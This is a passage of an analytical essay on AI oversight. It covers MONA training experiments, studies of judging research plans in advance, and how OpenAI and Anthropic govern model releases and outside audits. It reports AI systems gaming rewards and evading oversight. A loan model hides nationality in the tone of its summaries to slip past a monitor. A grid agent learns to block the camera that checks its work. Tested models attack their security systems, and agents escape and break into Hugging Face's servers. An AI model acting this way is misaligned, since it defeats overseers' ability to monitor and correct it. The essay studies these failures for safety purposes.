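The second task was a loan review. The model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that the correct decision always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A model that obeyed the rule therefore could not get a perfect score.

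With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor almost never objected. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was listed as Welsh, but "very little disposable income" when the same application listed her as English. To confirm that this affected the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The model with ordinary training then performed much worse, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected and stayed near the best score possible without nationality.

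This result is striking for anyone who relies on an agent's explanations, because the monitor saw everything the model wrote. But it does not show that the penalty taught the model to hide nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded it in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the training.

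The third setting was a grid on which an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a block falling in. Each block earned 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01, so an agent scored higher by blocking the camera's view and pushing in both blocks, as long as this took fewer than 100 extra moves. An agent trained to look one step ahead, as in MONA, did not learn to do this, but agents with longer horizons did.

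In the grid, the researchers also made the overseer worse by adding random noise to her scores. The noisier the scores, the further ahead an agent had to look to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon was long enough for the agent to do the task well yet too short for the hack. But the researchers derived the scores from a program that already played properly, and a real overseer has no such program.

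These results are good evidence that the mechanism works where a multi-step hack exists and training can find it. They do not show how often those conditions hold in practice. Farquhar and colleagues also report an inconclusive fourth setting, in which two agents could profit by taking turns to win auctions at very low prices. They expected ordinary training to produce this collusion, but the agents tried it and then went back to bidding normally, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

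### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

An overseer who doubts her foresight may be tempted to wait for the outcome before giving a score. The researchers tested a version of this in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. Training still optimised only one step ahead, but the model again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, because this led the frozen copy to decisions that scored well.

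An overseer can let outcomes into her scores to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at a score | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| She asks whether the step would help her finish the task herself | She marks down good plans that she could not carry out |
| She predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | She overlooks a flaw in the step |
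| She asks better predictors, such as a prediction market | They foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| She finishes the task herself and scores the result | The agent's first step steers her into completing the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Training rewards any hack that the simulation allows |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

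They expect the second way to be right in many cases, and they used it in the main experiments. The prediction market shows how relying on expertise can go wrong. If traders in the loan task noticed the coded nationality, they would correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would reward the code without learning of it.

### What the method gives up

In 2016, on move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because an overseer scoring it before the outcome was known would have thought it was a blunder.

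Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. In most work, a plan that scores well but that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and the overseer can't tell which. MONA discourages both kinds of plan, which is a reasonable tradeoff when a hidden failure would be disastrous but a poor one when the worst result is a slow shopping website.

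The drawback is smaller than it may seem, because an agent trained this way can do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step equals the value of letting an expert take over after it, the agent's measured results will be at least as good as the expert's. At each step, the agent can choose the action the expert would rate highest, even if she would not have thought of it. If the approval reflected perfect foresight, the agent's results would be the best possible. People can often recognise a good plan that they could not have written, which is also why it makes sense for programmers to approve a coding agent's plans.

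In January 2025 the researchers advised against training the AI systems of the time with MONA, because developers could probably still detect and patch reward hacks before the hacks caused catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable and nobody trusted the monitor to catch them all. The exception applies in more cases as agents gain access to bank accounts and customer databases.

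Two other limits would remain even with a good overseer. First, each step must be too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. The €48,000 transfer to a thief is a single step, so the method's only protection against it is the overseer's judgement. Second, MONA removes a reason to learn long-term tricks, but the agent may still have some. It may have acquired a tendency towards them elsewhere in its training, or come across one by accident.

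### How well can anyone judge a plan in advance?

MONA replaces the problem of detecting a long-term trick with that of judging a step before its results are known. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well people and AI models make such judgements in AI safety research, where results may take months and there is often no agreed way to score them. Ten researchers rated 135 research proposals written by an AI model, first alone and then after discussing them with a partner. The study used these ratings to select 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

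Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

Nobody carried out the research to see which proposal worked, so agreement with experts doesn't show that a judgment was right. The same limitation applies to the larger *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals with conference reviewers' scores for soundness. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong also objects that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web.

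For MONA, whether the overseer's errors are random or systematic matters more than the score of 60 per cent. Suppose an overseer prefers the better of two steps 60 per cent of the time and errs at random. The majority of 101 independent judgements would then be right about 98 per cent of the time, so the agent could still learn from them. But if the overseer always makes the same mistake, collecting more judgements doesn't help, and the agent will learn to exploit the mistake.

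The models in TASTE systematically gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question shown with it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. Their written justifications suggest that the question drove 42 per cent of their predictions on such pairs, but only 5 per cent when the two proposals answered different questions. An agent trained on the approval of such a model could earn high scores by echoing the question, whether or not its plan was good.

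AI models do much better when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, read the results and try again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the best human attempts, matching their score with less than half as much computing for its experiments. The two studies used different tasks and models, so feedback may not explain the whole contrast. But the contrast suggests why developers will be reluctant to stop basing rewards on outcomes, even where outcomes are easy to manipulate.

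The human experts in TASTE were not reliable overseers either. Before discussion, they agreed with one another on 53 per cent of comparisons, little better than chance. In the discussions, they disagreed most often because they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement reached 68 per cent only on comparisons where a researcher still felt strongly confident afterwards, which were fewer than one in five.

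A trainer could therefore ask overseers to score only the steps they feel sure about and give no approval to the rest. The agent would then learn less about unfamiliar plans, but it would also have fewer careless scores to exploit. Overseers could also take more time. Farquhar and colleagues would allow an entire research project to determine a single score, as long as the project does not use the outcome of the agent's own action.

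## Releasing an AI model: who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

An AI company has to judge a new model before anyone knows the results of releasing it, much like an overseer scoring a training step. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for this judgement. At both companies, management normally makes the final decision, and outsiders can criticise a release but rarely have formal power to stop it.

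### One release in seven stages

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas where models could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

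In autumn 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes most of the steps that led to the release.

*Observation* consisted of capability tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

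The conclusion that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity was an estimate. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

*Planning* produced safeguards against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions by itself. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests, added monitors that can stop suspicious activity, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In the tests that followed, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task they had been given. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

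Under the framework, the *decision* begins with a recommendation from an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The committee can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The release, which is the *action*, can follow directly because there is no separate *approval* stage. In the *audit*, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision.

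*Path to Astra* does not reveal what the advisory group recommended or who made the decision. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but attributes every judgement in the announcement to "we".

The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer and held back larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, and says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then. The announcement describes what the safeguards should achieve but sets no threshold for judging whether they are sufficient, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI restarted too early.

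By the time anyone decides whether to release a model, the company has already paid to train it, and its staff may have used it for weeks. Models can also be dangerous before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal tests had escaped and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

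In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, parts of which date from 2023. The 2025 version has the Safety Advisory Group assess every release the framework covers, but the November post says the company's judgements "may be reviewed" with the group. The difference may only be loose wording, but the new version should settle whether the group's review is still compulsory.

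### Who holds which role

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic's experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what may be developed or released. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

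Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those the company has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of the model's risks. The officer also approves individual development and release decisions.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts who draft the report, with comments from colleagues and usually from outside experts |
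| Approve | Chief executive or a designated person, who makes the decision itself | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in one special case also the board and the trust |
| Veto | The board may reverse a decision | None stated for ordinary cases; the board and the trust can withhold approval in the special case |
| Audit | Board committee; outside evaluators if OpenAI considers them warranted | Yearly outside check of procedure; outside review of Risk Reports in some cases |

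The special case is the *marginal risk* argument, in which a company concedes that AI in general is dangerous but maintains that its own model adds little risk because competitors' models pose the same danger. Every company in a race can make this argument at once, so a second consent makes sense here. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, also points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even when the company decides to proceed.

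The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only if the argument plays "a major role" in it, and the policy does not specify who judges that. If the chief executive and the officer judge it, they also decide whether they need anyone else's consent. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards after a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must then announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and find that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, but it does not need an additional approver.

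OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but this power works as a veto only if the board uses it before the release. Afterwards the company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo an attack that someone has already carried out with it.

### Who appoints the adviser

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and may reappoint them. The person who receives the group's advice can therefore replace a member whose advice is unwelcome by letting that member's term run out. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words cannot "filibuster". Fama and Jensen's separation between initiating decisions and ratifying them is weak here, because the chief executive is responsible for the company's products and also ratifies their release.

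Rotation has advantages too. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group. A spokesperson said one-year terms were meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Longer terms that leadership could not cut short would preserve most of this benefit and make it easier for members to say no.

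Anthropic's officer has to approve, which makes the officer's position stronger than that of OpenAI's group. But the officer is a member of staff, and the procedure for Risk Reports does not cover disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The policy gives other critics some protection. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports does not answer to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, a board member must also receive it.

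Anthropic shares more of the evidence inside the company than OpenAI does. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and the board and the trust receive the report and the internal criticism of it. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation on capability levels, with limits for very sensitive information. Its board committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand more, but it must first suspect that something is missing.

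### How often boards refuse

Boards of ordinary companies seldom overrule their managers. In *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach analysed the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3 per cent of the issues they discussed. Management gave them a single option in 99 per cent of cases.

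The second figure is more worrying than the first, because a board that sees one proposal can only accept it, reject it or send it back. Still, these boards were not entirely passive. They asked for more information on about 8 per cent of issues, and in 63 per cent of meetings they requested information, took an initiative of their own or departed from the chief executive's position.

A low refusal rate also makes a board's record hard to interpret. Suppose a board disagrees with 3.3 per cent of release decisions, independently each time. The chance that it accepts ten in a row is 0.967¹⁰, or about 71 per cent. If a developer's board has never blocked a model in ten releases, we cannot tell from that record whether it is as independent as an ordinary board or approves releases automatically. Eleven Israeli companies with a government shareholder are also only a rough guide to AI companies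 in California.

AI companies have documented some decisions to pause or delay models. OpenAI paused training runs in the summer and reported in November that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These delays set the company back, but OpenAI presents them as company decisions, so they do not show that the advisory group or the board can stop a release that the chief executive wants. A documented case of that would have to include the recommendation, the disagreement and the outcome.

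### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several companies' risk assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in those months that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Around the same time, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It reviewed an unredacted version dated 11 February and a revised version received on 3 March, and promised to update its opinion if the public version differed in a way that mattered. Without such a check, a company could obtain a favourable review of one document and publish another.

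In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering its models up to mid-July. The report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR examined this part of the report in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

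METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But it based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

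The agreement on "low" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Limited capability is a good reason to believe a model is safe today, but that reason disappears as models improve. If METR is right, the same safeguards and methods could support a mistaken "low" for a stronger model. The review also shows the value of access, since someone who had read only the public version would have thought too highly of the monitoring.

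However, METR could not have stopped anything. Its review appeared more than three months after the date the report covered. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust look at a report, and may later require this. That order would be more useful in the marginal-risk cases, where the board and the trust can still refuse.

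The policy requires a full outside review only if a model can either replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and if the public report omits information that an outside expert would need to assess the risk. The trust can also request a review. Since April 2026, the trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026), which makes it harder for management to pick friendly ones.

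The rules for reviewers are sensible. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on work for AI companies. It may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information, and it must judge whether the company's redactions were justified. But METR can bring about consequences only by publishing. That may still matter to a company that depends on public trust, and Anthropic writes that it wants reviewers' judgements to carry significant weight with the public and its staff.

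### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside reviewer also learns a great deal from talking to the people who built the model, who may know which documents the reviewer should ask for. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about such conversations.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

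Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied doing. According to the researchers' letter, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang warned that staff would now be afraid to raise concerns or to work closely with outsiders.

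OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach went beyond what the letter described and had nothing to do with raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. They also promised to keep working with outside organisations and said contracts with safety assessors were nearly complete.

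Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sympathises with the three and reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed them. Their belief is evidence of OpenAI's reputation rather than of what happened. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the researchers may not know everything the investigators found. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work.

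The case still exposes a weakness in outside audits. If an employee can lose her job for telling an auditor too much, and it is unclear how much is too much, she will say less than the rules allow. The company then controls what the auditor learns without refusing any requests. A contract could prevent this by listing what the auditor may see and protecting staff who answer questions within that list. Where reviewers are entitled to nearly all the evidence, as in a full review under Anthropic's policy, an employee has much less to reveal improperly.

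The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, among others. These bodies are supposed to check management's safety decisions. It would be a good test of that role for the board committee to determine independently whether the dismissals had restricted contact with METR. The committee could publish its conclusion without releasing personnel files.

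### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

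This would make outside audits routine at six large companies instead of an experiment at a few. But the auditors are appointed before the standards are set, so at first they may have to judge the companies against the companies' own rules. An auditor could then find that OpenAI followed its framework perfectly without establishing that the framework is strict enough.

Payment is another difficulty, because a company that hires an auditor can usually decline to hire it again. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron and signed its misleading accounts before both firms collapsed. The paper proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the people who examine those companies.

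Rosenbacke and colleagues also want supervisors of AI companies to have more power than auditors. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but compare it with banking, where a supervisor can first ask a question, then issue a warning, and finally give an order. The supervisor they propose could stop training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox.

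As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can see, no AI company has yet described who outside the company can block its decisions. Anthropic's trust is a partial exception, since it can block a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk. But a body with that power may not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, yet did not use its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

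### A named decision record

A supervisor with the power to stop a release would need a contract or a law. *Who Can Say No?* also contains a proposal that a company could adopt immediately by itself, which is to write a record of every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would answer five questions. Applied to Astra, it would have filled several gaps in OpenAI's announcement:

| Question | What *Path to Astra* contains |
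|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence? | Test results, but no names |
| Who challenged the decision beforehand, and what did they say? | Nothing |
| Who decided? | "We" |
| Could the company still stop or undo the decision? | Limited access at first, and monitors that can stop some activity |
| What happened afterwards? | A promise to continue testing and to share what OpenAI learns |

The challenge must come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release, and the record must show whether the decision maker accepted it, overrode it or ignored it. A supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary naming the person who decided, but challengers' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely. A company could withhold sensitive details but would have to disclose that the record exists.

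Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to also cover earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, because a release may be only the last of hundreds. This addresses the gap between formal and effective decisions. A record of the September release would not show whether someone had dismissed a warning in May. In OpenAI's case, engineers noticed some unauthorised internet traffic from the agents in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

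People who expect to be named in a record may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. They therefore want reviewers to judge whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, even if the result was bad. That would help, though a public angry about a disaster may still judge the person by the result.

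The record would not change anything by itself, either. They write that if nobody can correct or punish a bad decision, "the name is decoration". They suggest counting the decisions that changed after a challenge, which is more informative than counting stopped releases. A company with no stopped releases and twelve changed plans may have a healthy safety process. But it could also inflate the count with trivial changes, so somebody independent would have to read a sample of the changes.

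No AI company has run a controlled test of the proposal, and the paper's evidence consists of comparisons with older institutions such as banks, courts and aviation. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. Still, the record would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and most of its contents should already exist if the company follows its own rules. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, OpenAI already promises a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Adding the decision maker's name and any objections would take little extra work.

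### The companies' case for deciding themselves

Anthropic's main argument is about competition. An earlier version of its policy committed it to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. If one careful company paused while others continued, it argues, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. An outside body that could stop only Anthropic might therefore make the world less safe.

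This argument is serious, but it also obviously appeals to a company that would prefer not to stop. Its strength depends on how much safer the careful company is, which outsiders can assess only if they see the evidence. It also applies only to rules that bind a single company. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. To get there, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the power to stop a release should take effect only once enough companies have signed.

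Another reason to keep the release decision inside the company is that the people who trained a model know its weaknesses best. An inexperienced supervisor might block a harmless model and approve a dangerous one. Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for outside reviews of this kind, and calls its own an experiment. Outside review also adds a security risk, since each additional person who sees a model's details or weaknesses could leak them.

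The need for speed can also be a reason to let management decide. OpenAI's rule against filibusters means a committee cannot delay an urgent decision, such as withdrawing a model or releasing a fix. But withdrawing a model and releasing one need different rules. A company could let its chief executive stop a model alone but require a second approval to release one. Delaying a launch rarely leads to deaths, although a model that helps defenders repair software before criminals attack it may be an exception.

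These arguments would still hold if someone other than the chief executive appointed the safety advisers and the company published their objections. OpenAI could let its board committee choose the Safety Advisory Group, and could publish how often leadership overrode the group. Anthropic could state what happens when its officer and its chief executive disagree. Both companies would still make the final decision, and would have to slow down only if their own advisers gave them a reason.
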